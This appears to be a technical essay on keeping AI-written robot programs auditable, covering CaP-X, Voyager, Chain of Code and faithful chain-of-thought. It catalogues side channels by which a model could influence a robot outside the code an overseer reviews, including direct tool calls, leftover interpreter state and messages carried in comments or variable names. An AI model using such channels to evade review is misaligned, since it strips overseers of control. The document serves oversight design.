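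The condition for causal completeness can hold even for systems in which a network carries out a written description instead of code. Once the system has chosen a description, the network that proposed it has no further influence, and the weights of the network that carries it out count as a dependency. However, a programmer can determine from Python's documentation what changing 0.05 to 0.10 in a program will do, while the effect of replacing "near" with "beside" in a description depends on learned weights.

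Further training can move those weights away from the plain meaning of the words. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a game in which an instructor sees a shape and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. The right button depends on the shape. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that names the right button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds with probability

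$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

The second term is there because two reversals cancel out. Suppose the executor starts with a decent grasp of English, at $\theta_E = 0.6, but the instructor starts with a poor one, at $\theta_I = 0.3$. The pair succeeds 46% of the time. Because the instructor usually names the wrong button, the executor can improve the result by obeying less often, and training pushes $\theta_E$ down faster than it pushes $\theta_I$ up. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever the two values initially sum to less than 1, $\theta_E$ ends at 0. The pair then always succeeds, but with "push red" used to mean "push blue".

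The same thing happened to a lesser degree in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network picked from 500 common English instructions and an executor network controlled the army. Training the two together on wins and losses raised their win rate from 30% to 66%, but the executor sometimes responded to "create spearman" by making a swordsman. It won only 48% of games when paired with an instructor that had only imitated human players and so used words as people do. Part of that drop may come from the second instructor's weaker strategy. Training one executor with several instructors, each playing under different rules, reduced the drift in meaning but did not remove it.

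*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports that speaker and listener networks trained together form private conventions even when their sentences are fluent and match what they describe.

Python's interpreter does not learn from an agent's successes, so the meaning of `while` cannot drift in this way. The problem can still occur in text that a program passes to a network. In `run_skill("tidy the table")`, the interpreter only passes the words to the skill network. If a developer trained that network together with the model that writes the programs, "tidy" could acquire a meaning shared by the two networks but different from its ordinary one.

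### Making the written reasoning the cause of the answer

The same idea also appears outside robotics, in work on chain-of-thought, the text in which a language model reasons step by step before it answers. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the answer need not follow from this text. In one of its examples, a boy sells some of his 13 Lego sets at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left, and the model has to work out how many sets remain. Its reasoning multiplies and adds these numbers to reach $200, but it then answers 0, which doesn't follow from anything in the text. The correct answer is 2. If someone corrected the reasoning by hand and asked for a new answer, the model might still give the same wrong one.

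Their remedy has two stages. In the first, which they call translation, the model turns the question into a chain of comments and formal code. In the second, a deterministic solver, such as the Python interpreter, runs the code and produces the answer. One question concerns Royce, who takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob, who takes two hours. The code is essentially this:

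```python
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
answer = minutes_royce
```

The solver returns 280. If someone changes the 2 in the first line to 3, it must return 400. The argument is that a faithful explanation has to represent the process that produced the answer, and here that process is running the code. This process has the same form as $B = \mathrm{Run}(C, L, E)$, with an answer in place of a robot's behaviour.

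In a test of the solver's contribution, the model wrote the same kind of chain but then stated the answer itself. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. On household tasks for a robot, it hardly changed, going from 89.3% to 90.3%. With the solver, the model wrote only a goal for these tasks, such as having a can in the bin and a sponge with the user, and a planning program worked out the steps. The solver did not make the plans better, but it still guaranteed that they came from the written goal.

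The guarantee starts only when the code is complete. Lyu and colleagues state that the translation stage remains opaque, so nobody can tell from the chain why the model wrote that code. This matters most when the code contains facts supplied by the model. For example, to decide whether an apple sinks, the model writes down a density of 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and the solver compares them. The solver compares them correctly, but a model that had already settled on an answer could have chosen densities to fit it, and the solver would have returned the same result.

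A right answer also does not mean that the code is sound. Among reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, human reviewers accepted 92% for mathematics problems but only 67% for StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For example, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests after wrongly writing that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

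*Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly pairs language models with logic solvers, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This kind of faithfulness is stronger than causal completeness because it requires the code to match the question, while causal completeness requires only that the code produce the result. A robot that runs a badly mistaken program can still be causally complete, and the overseer can find the mistake in the program's text before the robot moves.

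### Side channels

A function that calls the model partway through a run can look like any other primitive. For example, when a program calls `parse_obj`, a function from Liang and colleagues, the model writes new code for it during the run.

For "the left most block", the inner code looks up the blocks' positions and picks the one with the smallest horizontal coordinate, which a person could check. For "sea-colored block", in a similar prompt, the model writes only the name `'blue block'`. The model made the step from sea to blue internally, and the code contains only the result. The same researchers' whiteboard-drawing system also uses the model to turn descriptions of shapes into lists of points, so a program with an instruction to draw a pyramid does not determine what the robot will draw.

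Repeated runs may look identical while the model is connected, because the researchers set the model to pick the most likely text, but the program stops at the first call to `parse_obj` once the model is disconnected. An object detector keeps working because it is a separate network, so it counts as a dependency rather than a side channel. But if a developer uses one model both to write the programs and to interpret the camera images, disconnecting it also stops the robot from recognising objects, so perception is a side channel too.

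**A model that stands in for the interpreter.** Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, open this route deliberately. Some tasks are hard to express in code, such as deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic. Their system lets the model write a call to a function that does not exist and then has the model simulate the result. Take this program:

```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
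answer += 1
```

Python runs the first line and sets `answer` to 0. The second line fails because `is_sarcastic` is undefined. The system then shows the model the question, the earlier lines and the variables' current values. The model writes the new values, here `answer = 1`. Python resumes with the third line and ends with 2.

Li and colleagues compared ways of running such programs on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using a model from 2022:

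| What runs the code | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Python, with the model simulating lines that fail | 84% |
| The model alone, writing out the variables at each step | 63% |
| The model alone, giving only the final answer | 57% |
| Python alone | 48% |

Developers therefore have an incentive to open this side channel. The researchers also used the method on a real robot, where the model judged which pieces of rubbish were compostable before the robot picked them up. A reader cannot tell from the program's text which pieces the robot will take.

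This route is wider than it first appears because the model takes over any line that causes an error, including a misspelled function name that would normally stop the program. The model also writes the new values of the variables, so a line about sarcasm could in principle change an unrelated number. In a replay without the model, the program stops at the first line that Python cannot run. A developer can often avoid the side channel by asking for the judgements in advance and putting them in the program as a list, such as banana peel, yes, and plastic fork, no. An overseer can read that list, but it will not cover an object that the robot first sees during the run.

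**Direct calls alongside code.** Many current agents can act with or without a program. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. An agent can call the robot's functions one at a time, or combine the same functions in a Python program and submit it through a tool named `run_code`. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. The benchmark measures skill, so it doesn't need to block either route.

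The model's direct calls to functions that cause actions matter for oversight because they appear in no program. Replaying only the saved programs will omit some of the logged movements, so later programs will start with objects in the wrong places. To prevent these calls, the developer can remove every function that causes an action from the model's list of tools and leave only the tool that runs code. Logging each movement with the program that caused it provides a further check, because any movement without a program is then easy to find.

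A model that can interrupt a running program also affects behaviour from outside the program. Replaying the saved program reveals an interruption when the replay continues past the point where the original run ended.

**Leftover interpreter state.** Agents that work over several turns may keep the same interpreter running, so variables and functions from one program remain available to the next. Liang and colleagues present this as an advantage because later programs can build on earlier functions. But if the first program contains `speed = 0.1` and the fifth contains `robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=speed, z=0)`, an overseer who reads only the fifth cannot tell how fast the robot will move.

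In a fresh interpreter, the fifth program stops with an error because `speed` does not exist. The problem is harder to detect when an earlier program has replaced a familiar function, such as `get_pos`, with its own version. The replay then uses the original function and runs without an error, but the robot goes somewhere else. Leftover state is a dependency, so the equation holds if $L$ includes it. It acts as a side channel only if the overseer inspects just the latest program's text. Starting a fresh interpreter for each program solves the problem. If the agent needs to keep earlier results, the system can instead show the overseer every stored variable and function.

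The interpreter skips comments, so deleting them doesn't change the run. But when the system adds the finished program to the model's next prompt, a comment such as "the guard rail is loose on the left" may determine which program the model writes next.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues provide some evidence that comments can strongly affect the code that follows them. On questions about family relationships, accuracy was 58.9% when the examples in the prompt contained comments and 9.3% when they did not, but on GSM8K, removing the comments made almost no difference. Comments can also disagree with the code beside them. On mathematics problems, the researchers checked whether each piece of code used exactly the earlier results that its comment listed, and whether the comments described a possible order of steps. Between 1.0% and 8.9% of the outputs, depending on the dataset, failed at least one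 check.

A developer can strip the comments from the copy of the program that goes into the next prompt. The model still benefits from writing them, and the overseer can still read them. But the model could put the same message in a variable name or in text that the program prints, so stripping comments only partly prevents it from passing messages to the next prompt.

### Several turns

Causal completeness holds for one program at a time. Let $O_t$ be what the model receives after turn $t$, such as printed output, error messages and images. The next turn then has two parts:

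$$C_{t+1} = M(C_1, O_1, \ldots, C_t, O_t)$$

$$B_{t+1} = \mathrm{Run}(C_{t+1}, L_{t+1}, E_{t+1})$$

The model produces the program in the first equation and does not appear in the second. If a cup slips while the first program runs, the second program may grip harder, try a different angle or leave the cup on the floor.

In the extreme case, each program consists of one call, such as `robot.move(0.1)`. Every program then passes the replay test, even though the model is in effect controlling the robot directly, generating each call after receiving the result of the last one. A developer who reports that an agent is causally complete should therefore also report how much of a task a typical program covers.

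One way to remove the model from the sequence is to require a single program for the whole task, but this can greatly reduce the success rate, as it did in the small comparison by Ge and colleagues. A compromise is to have the program handle the failures the model can foresee, with loops and `if` branches, and to require a new approval for anything else.

Developers can also measure what influences the model between turns. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a method that starts by restoring the agent's exact state at a chosen step. A developer could do this at the end of a turn, ask the model for the next program many times, and repeat the requests with one comment removed from the history. Because the model's output varies, a single pair of programs proves little, but a consistent difference between the two groups would mean that the comment affects the program the model writes next.

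### How much a program can carry

A causally complete program can contain a neural network, which makes it at least as complicated as the network. It can also be simple enough for a reader to work out what it will do in any situation. For example, Liang and colleagues had a model write a controller for a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance an upright pole. The controller receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. It adds the last two and moves the cart left if the sum is negative and right otherwise.

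A network for the same job needs only two lines of calculation:

```python
h = np.maximum(0, W1 @ obs + b1)
direction = np.argmax(W2 @ h + b2)
```

The first line multiplies the four observations in `obs` by a table of weights, adds further constants and replaces negative results with zero. The second does a similar calculation to get two scores and picks the direction with the higher one. With 64 units in the middle, the size that Andreas and colleagues used for an agent that hunted for treasure in a simple game, the tables contain

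$$4 \times 64 + 64 + 64 \times 2 + 2 = 450$$

constants. If each lies between −1 and 1 and has four decimal places, it takes at most eight characters, as in `-0.1234,`. The constants therefore fit into 3,600 characters, or 45 lines of 80 characters. Larger networks grow quickly:

| Middle layers | Constants | Characters | Lines of 80 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, of 64 units | 450 | 3,600 | 45 |
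| Two, of 64 units | 4,610 | 36,880 | 461 |
| Two, of 512 units | 266,242 | about 2.1 million | about 26,600 |

A model is unlikely to guess good weights, but an agent could train the network in one program and copy the weights into the next. It could also write a short program that trains the network during the run, in which case even a limit on program length would not keep the behaviour simple.

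The network passes both parts of the replay test. It runs without the language model, and changing one constant has exactly the calculated effect. But a person would have to do the calculation to know what that effect is.

The program is a causal bottleneck because all of the model's influence has to pass through it, but it isn't necessarily an informational bottleneck, which would limit how much can pass. One constant with four decimal places can take 19,999 values, which is about 14 bits, and 450 of them carry about 6,400 bits. By comparison, choosing one of 500 instructions in MiniRTS conveyed less than 9 bits. A developer who wants a narrow channel has to create it separately, for example by limiting both the number of constants in a program and the functions that could generate more. Even a narrow channel needs fixed rules of interpretation. In MiniRTS, the executor sometimes made swordsmen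 when the instruction called for spearmen.

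## Choosing how much each callable function does

The functions that a program may call also determine how much of the robot's behaviour is written out in the program. A developer could give a kitchen robot a single function, `make_tea()`, and the program for making tea would be one line long. With functions that only read the camera and set joint angles, the same job might take hundreds of lines. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from running their own programs, says that high-level functions supply knowledge of the task, while low-level ones leave more of the reasoning to the agent.

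When the callable functions are high-level, programs are short, and an overseer can see the plan but not how the robot carries it out. Low-level functions make programs longer and let the overseer see the geometry, but the plan is harder to pick out.

### Two ways to lift a red cube

CaP-X contains a good example. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote code for the task "lift the red cube" with each kind of function. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, the lead author's doctoral thesis, prints both versions. Without its comments and import line, the high-level program is:

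```python
grasp_pos, grasp_quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
lift_pos = grasp_pos + np.array([0, 0, 0.2])
goto_pose(lift_pos, grasp_quat)
```

The first call returns a position for the gripper and a quaternion (four numbers that describe an orientation). The robot opens its gripper, approaches the cube from 10 cm away, closes the gripper and raises it by 20 cm. The printed program does the whole task in 22 lines, 7 of them code.

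The low-level version has 37 lines, 20 of them code, and replaces only the call to `sample_grasp_pose`. Its central steps, slightly shortened, are:

```python
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
if not masks:
    return
mask = max(masks, key=lambda x: x["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, intrinsics, mask)
best_grasp = camera_pose @ grasps[np.argmax(scores)]
```

The first line segments the image, using a neural network to mark the pixels it classifies as a red cube. If there are several candidates, the program keeps the highest-scoring one. A second network, inside `plan_grasp`, then proposes ways to hold the object and scores each one. The last line picks the top-scoring grasp and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the room's.

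The arm still has to move, which requires inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper at a chosen position and orientation. Another low-level program from CaP-X uses two calls to `solve_ik`, each paired with a call to `move_to_joints`, for the approach that `goto_pose` handles in one call.

| What a reader wants to know | High-level program | Low-level version |
|---|---|---|
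| What the robot will do | Grasp the cube and lift it 20 cm | Choose a grasp; the movements come later |
| How it finds the cube | Not shown | Takes the best-scoring image region for "red cube" |
| What happens if it finds none | Not shown | The program stops |
| Which grasp it uses | Not shown | The one with the highest score, at any angle |

The short program makes it easy to see that nothing checks whether the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot will go through the lifting motion even if the grasp missed. The long version shows that the robot may grasp at any angle, which matters on a crowded table because tilted grasps in other CaP-X tests often led the arm to knock over neighbouring objects.

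Longer code also has more room for mistakes that a reader can miss. The low-level version gets its quaternion from the standard library function `as_quat`, which puts the *w* component last, but `solve_ik` expects *w* first. If the program passed the four numbers on in that order, the gripper would turn the wrong way without any error message. The printed code stops before that point, so a later line may have reordered them.

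### What the functions still hide

Even the low-level functions contain undocumented steps. According to its documentation, `plan_grasp` applies no offsets, but its code, which Fu and colleagues print in full, shifts every grasp 12 cm along the gripper's axis. `solve_ik` then shifts the target back by 10.7 cm, which its documentation does not mention. The shifts nearly cancel when a grasp goes straight from `plan_grasp` to `solve_ik`. But if a program gives `solve_ik` a fixed position, a reader who trusts the documentation will misjudge the position of the robot's hand by more than 10 cm.

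High-level functions can hide larger errors. In one attempt at restacking cubes, `sample_grasp_pose` returned a position near the robot's base, about 65 cm from the cube, and the program used it without checking it. The printed output showed the mismatch, and the model added a check to its next program. *MobiAgent* (2026), which compares another system with CaP-X on a mobile robot, reports that the same function there runs the grasp network and substitutes a rule-of-thumb grasp if the network proposes nothing. The program's text is the same whether the grasp comes from the network or the rule of thumb.

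*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that nothing in such programs checks what the perception functions return, so the accuracy of those functions limits what any program can achieve. But one low-level program in CaP-X does include a check. After grasping the red cube, it looks for the cube again, estimates its height and retries if it is not at least 15 cm up. The check uses the same segmentation network, so if the network had confused two objects, it could repeat the mistake. The program is also more than a hundred lines long, mostly because of the geometry.

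An overseer might still want such detail. For example, if the first detector finds nothing, a program for wiping up a brown spill searches the image for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". An overseer who reads this code can object that a cup of coffee is also a brown liquid. If the program called a single `wipe_spill()` function instead, the overseer would never see that search.

### What CaP-X measured

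High-level functions also make it hard to tell whether the model or the engineers solved the problem. As Fu points out, a model that calls `pick_and_place()` may have contributed only the order of the steps, because engineers had already solved the hard part. To separate the model's contribution from the engineers', CaP-X varies how much each function does.

Its 187 simulated tasks come from three existing robot simulators. The main benchmark uses seven of these tasks: lifting, stacking and restacking cubes, wiping a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. The twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs under conditions called tiers, with 100 trials per task in each tier.

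| Tier | Turns | Functions | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | High-level | Positions estimated from camera data |
| S3 | One | Low-level | Camera data, and examples of how to use each function |
| S4 | One | Low-level | Camera data, without the examples |
| M1 | Several | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and errors |
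| M2 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus written descriptions of the images |
| M4 | Several | Low-level | As S3, plus output, errors and descriptions |

Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1, but only the step from S3 to S2 changes the level of the functions. The other two steps add usage examples and exact positions. Programs with high-level functions crashed less often, but this explains only part of the improvement. The single-turn results leave out restacking because models given only a simple instruction did not check how the cubes were stacked at the start.

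*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) notes that high-level functions helped small models most. A developer who wants the program itself to contain the geometry will therefore need a stronger model to write it.

The human reference of 88.5% is demanding because it comes from engineers' finished scripts, while the models are judged on first drafts. The programmers, who also wrote the paper, needed a few hours for each of the simple cube tasks, but two to three weeks each for peg insertion and the two-armed handover.

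With several turns, low-level functions no longer held back the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, which did better in M4 than in S2 and about as well as in M3. But the overseer then has to approve several programs instead of one. The attempts themselves also take longer. In the cube-stacking task, the average attempt took 20 seconds in S2 and 114 seconds in M3, with no one pausing to review the programs.

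These results all concern whether the robots succeeded. Nobody in the study had to predict a robot's behaviour from a program, so any conclusion about readability is an inference from the printed examples.

### Why descriptions worked better than images

Compared with M1, which used only text output, camera images lowered success and written descriptions raised it. The descriptions, written by a model, covered the whole scene at the start and, after each turn, what had changed and whether the task looked complete.

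Fu and colleagues suggest that models make poor use of pictures while programming because they rarely train on code together with pictures of a robot carrying it out. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The describing model also did extra work, comparing images and judging progress as instructed. It was always Gemini 3 Pro, so weaker models could benefit from its better image understanding, but that cannot explain the gain when Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the programs.

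The descriptions give an overseer something to check before the next program runs. In one task, the robot had to take the blue cube from a tower and put it on the yellow one. According to the model's description, the blue cube was at the bottom, under the yellow and green ones, so the robot would have to take the tower apart first. A person can compare that description with the picture, then check that the program moves the green cube first. Descriptions can also mislead the agent, and wrong judgements about whether a task was complete caused some of the failures.

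### CaP-Agent0 and its nine functions

The researchers combined the methods that had worked into one agent, CaP-Agent0, which uses low-level functions, several turns and written descriptions. At each turn it collects nine candidate programs, and another model call merges them into one. In the strongest version, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write three of the nine. The merged programs tended to include fallbacks from the start, so the agent needed fewer turns, and an overseer would have fewer programs to approve.

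CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. Its success rates were 97% for lifting a cube, 98% for stacking, 100% for wiping, 89% for restacking, 74% for the two-armed lift, 20% for the handover and 0% for inserting the peg. It averaged 68%, well below the human scripts' 88.5%, even though it could look at the result and try again while the human scripts ran once.

On 30 further tasks, the researchers changed either the instructions or the positions of objects, and found both the agent and the trained policies unreliable. With new instructions, the agent averaged 14% to 18% across the three groups of tasks, against at most 1% for the best policy. With new positions, the policy did better than the agent in two of the three groups.

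The agent also had a small library of functions that, like the skill library of the Minecraft agent Voyager, reuses code from earlier successes. The researchers collected the function definitions from all successful S3 programs, and Gemini 3 Pro picked out logic that recurred and was not tied to one task. Eight of the nine resulting functions do geometry, such as turning camera pixels into points in the room. One of these eight produces quaternions with *w* first, the order `solve_ik` requires, so a program that uses it avoids the ordering mistake.

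The ninth, `select_top_down_grasp`, makes a choice. If θ is the angle between the gripper's approach and straight down, the function accepts a grasp only if

$$\cos\theta > t$$

and returns the accepted grasp with the highest score, or nothing if none qualifies. The default threshold $t$ is 0.8, which allows tilts of up to about 37 degrees.

Two of the printed programs use this function differently. The one for stacking cubes and a ball tries a limit of 0.8, then 0.5, which allows 60 degrees, and then gives up on the object. The one for the tower of cubes falls back on the highest-scoring grasp at any angle. An overseer can spot this difference in a few lines without following the vector arithmetic. For a choice like this, it seems good to put the formula inside the function and leave the limit and the fallback in the program.

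### Does training for success make programs harder to read?

CaP-RL, the last part of CaP-X, trains the model that writes the programs. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. During training, the model writes several programs for a task, the simulator runs them, and the training makes the more successful ones more likely. It used exact positions, because with camera data a correct program can fail through bad luck and the model would learn the wrong lesson. The tests then used camera data:

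| Task | Before training | After training | Human script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The reward depended only on what happened in the simulator, so readable code earned no extra reward. In principle, the model could have learned to write code that works for reasons no reader can follow.

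The paper prints one program from before training and one from after, both for putting a red cube on a green one. The first has six lines. It moves the gripper to a point 5 cm above the green cube and opens it, without having picked up the red cube. Its last comment incorrectly describes this as releasing the red cube. The second program has nine lines. It measures both cubes, grasps the red one, calculates the right height from the measurements and releases the cube. The names are still plain, and the comments now match what the code does.

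The trained program is therefore at least as easy to read. But it never opens the gripper before reaching for the cube, so it works only if the gripper starts open. If every training run starts with the gripper open, a success-based reward doesn't favor programs that open it first.

One pair of programs is far too little evidence to tell whether training for success changes readability. The researchers chose the pair to illustrate an improvement, the training was short, and high-level functions leave little room for obscure code. A proper test would sample many programs from before and after training, preferably ones that call low-level functions, and ask people to predict what each program does.

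### Choosing a level by the possible harm

A developer can choose the level separately for each function by asking what would happen if a hidden step went wrong and whether anything would stop the robot in time.

Coordinate conversions can usually stay hidden inside a function. A mistake in one could send the arm to the wrong place, but the calculation follows the same rules every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly once, which is less risky than writing it again in each program. Fu and colleagues provided ready-made conversion functions for one of their real robots because models that wrote their own sometimes got them wrong.

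Settings that could injure someone, such as speed and force, should appear in the program. On that robot, `goto_pose` accepts an optional force limit. If the developer made the limit compulsory, every program would contain a number that an overseer could question. Exposing a setting can also improve performance. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes GenCHiP, whose programs can set how far the arm yields on contact. This setting, together with estimates of objects' positions, made the system more than three times as successful on one set of contact-heavy tasks and four times as successful on another.

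Where picking up the wrong object would be dangerous, the program should show how the robot identifies the right one. In CaP-X, a search for a can of alphabet soup often returned the tomato sauce. The same mistake with medicine bottles could poison someone. A function for fetching medicine should stop if the identification is uncertain, and the program should separately check the label before the gripper closes.

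A function that consults a model can give the agent a side channel, a way to influence actions other than through the code it writes. The same real robot has a function called `query_vlm`, which sends images and a question to Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro also writes the programs, the developer should remove the function or collect the answers before the program runs.

Steps that can't be undone should have their own functions. With `clear_fridge()`, an overseer approves the search and the disposal together. Splitting it into `find_expired_food()` and `discard(item)` lets the system pause after the search so that a person can look at the list.

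For some movements, there may be no level at which the code is both readable and works well. CaP-X found programs brittle at tasks that need continuous feedback during contact, such as inserting a peg or pouring, and suggests leaving such movements to a trained policy. The developer then has to limit the policy's effects from outside. When a robot pours hot water, for example, the program could set how long it may pour and how far the kettle may move, and separate software could stop the arm at those limits.

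## Tracing what a program depends on

A program can fully determine what an agent does even when most of the instructions are in other files. The CaP-X program, for example, calls `sample_grasp_pose` to choose the grasp. To predict the agent's behaviour, an overseer has to follow each call to the code, network or service behind it.

How far they can follow it depends on what is there:

| Dependency | Example | What an overseer can inspect | How it can change while the program stays the same |
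|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library | Code that plans a route | Its source code | An update installs a new version |
| Neural network behind a function name | `detect_object` | Test results, but not readable rules | Someone retrains or replaces it |
| Stored skill | A function that the agent wrote last week | Its source code and everything it calls | The agent rewrites it |
| Remote service | A payment or weather service | Its documentation and past replies | The provider changes it at any time |
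| Version or setting | A detector's confidence threshold | Configuration files | Another part of the system overwrites it |

One call can involve several of these. For example, `detect_object` might be a library function that runs a network and compares the network's confidence with a threshold from a settings file. A function that calls the program-writing model while the program is running is a side channel, which a developer should close rather than trace.

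### How Voyager builds its skill library

Stored skills need special care because the agent writes them itself and later programs build on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, described an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools. Voyager writes JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft character, and keeps the programs that work. CaP-X's nine reusable functions also came from successful programs, but Voyager's library keeps growing as the agent plays. The cycle works like this:

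1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining a certain number of blocks. Its prompt, which the researchers call the automatic curriculum, lists the character's possessions and surroundings and the tasks that succeeded or failed before. The prompt rules out building tasks because the text that describes the game would not show whether a structure was right.
2. The system retrieves five stored skills and puts their code into the next prompt.
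3. GPT-4 writes a new function, which may call those skills, and the system runs it in the game.
4. A separate GPT-4 prompt, the critic, receives the task and the character's state after the run. It decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do.
5. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the function with the help of the critique, the game's messages and any errors. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.
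6. After a success, the system stores the function in the library.

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), an extension of the system, gives the default limit as three attempts instead of four. Readers who need the exact number can check the installed code.

To store a skill, the system has GPT-3.5 describe the function in at most six sentences. It then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it, and the system adds recent feedback from the game. Let $q$ be this combined text, $d_i$ the description of skill $i$, and $e$ the embedding. The system picks the five skills with the highest values of

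$$\mathrm{sim}\big(e(q), e(d_i)\big)$$

where sim measures how close two embeddings are. The skill's code does not appear in this expression. A skill with a misleading description can therefore rank first, while a better one with a vague description stays in the library unused. GPT-4 does see the code of the five retrieved skills and can decide not to use them. But the procedure does not add the code of other skills that those five call.

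In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, and replacing the curriculum with a random one cut it by 93%.

The library made little difference to simple tools. Voyager needed an average of 6 rounds to make a wooden tool with the library and 7 without it. For an iron tool it needed 21 and 29, and only the version with the library ever made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The researchers then put the character into a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks:

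| Task | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two of three runs succeeded) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

These averages come from at most three runs each, with a model from early 2023. Voyager's skill library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which solved none of the four tasks alone but solved three of them at least once with the library. An agent's programs can therefore include skills that the agent had no part in testing.

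### What the critic lets through

Voyager keeps the programs its critic approves, but the critic's prompt doesn't include the code. The prompt contains the task and facts such as the character's position, health and possessions. If the task is to get a wood log, a program that takes one from a villager's house passes as easily as one that cuts down a tree.

The critic can also misjudge the outcome. It sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which dead spiders leave behind, as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. After a mistake like this, the agent only has to try again. Accepting a failed program is worse because the program then stays in the library. Smyth and Suglia checked for this in their version, whose critic also receives screenshots. The agent tried to build five structures ten times each. The critic counted 20 successes, but the researchers confirmed only 18, and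 both wrongly accepted structures were pyramids.

Even a correct verdict covers only the run that the critic judged. One of the skills that Wang and colleagues print makes planks from wood. With simpler names and without its messages, it is:

```javascript
const log = logNames.find(name => count(name) > 0);
if (!log) {
  await mineWoodLog(bot);
}
const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];
await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);
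```

The first line looks for a type of log among the character's possessions. If there is none, the program mines one but does not repeat the search, so `log` stays empty. The program then finds no matching type of plank, and the last line stops with an error. The skill works if the character already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic accepted it, but it fails when the character has none, which is the situation the `if` branch is there to handle.

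Another printed skill is named `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`. It looks for a type of stone below height zero, saves the result in an unused variable, and then calls `mineBlock(bot, "cobbled_deepslate", 10)`. That call accepts matching blocks at any height within 32 blocks of the character, so the mining step does not enforce the height limit in the function's name and final message.

A model that describes this code could easily repeat the error. The description prompt also tells GPT-3.5 to leave out helper functions, the smaller functions that may come before the main one. In the prompt's example, the description of a stone-mining skill mentions that the character crafts a wooden pickaxe if it has none. The code for this step is a call to `craftWoodenPickaxe`, so a reader has to open another function to learn where the wood comes from.

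### From one line to a hole in a wall

Many of Voyager's skills call functions that the researchers wrote by hand, such as `mineBlock`. Suppose a program contains this line:

```javascript
await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3);
```

A reader would expect the character to find three blocks of iron ore and dig them up. The calls behind the line form a tree:

```
mineBlock
├── findBlocks: search within 32 blocks
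└── collectBlock.collect
    ├── pathfinder: walk there, perhaps digging or building
    ├── tool plugin: choose a tool, perhaps from a chest
    ├── mine the block and pick up what it drops
    └── store items in a chest if the character can carry no more
```

The prompt shows GPT-4 a short version of `mineBlock`, which finds up to three matching blocks and passes them to `collect`, a function from the collectBlock plugin. The version that runs also checks that the block's name exists, as described in a developer's notes, *minecraft gameplay and voyager seed skills* (2026), and counts the searches that find nothing. Once the count passes ten, it stops the program with an error. Because the count carries over between calls, the same line can print a harmless message early in a run and end the program later.

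The longer version also looks for up to 1,024 matching blocks and passes `collect` an option named `count`, set to three. The *mineflayer-collectblock API documentation* lists four options, but not `count`. According to the same page, the character collects every block on the list it receives. If the installed copy of the plugin ignored `count`, the character would keep mining after the third block, so an overseer has to check which copy the system uses.

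To reach the ore, `collect` relies on another library, which searches for the cheapest route. The documentation of *Mineflayer-pathfinder* confirms that the character may break and place blocks on the way, and that the default settings allow both:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `canDig` | true | The character may break blocks in its way |
| `allow1by1towers` | true | It may climb by stacking blocks under itself |
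| `digCost` and `placeCost` | 1 | Each broken or placed block adds this much to the cost of a route |
| `canOpenDoors` | false | It does not open gates |

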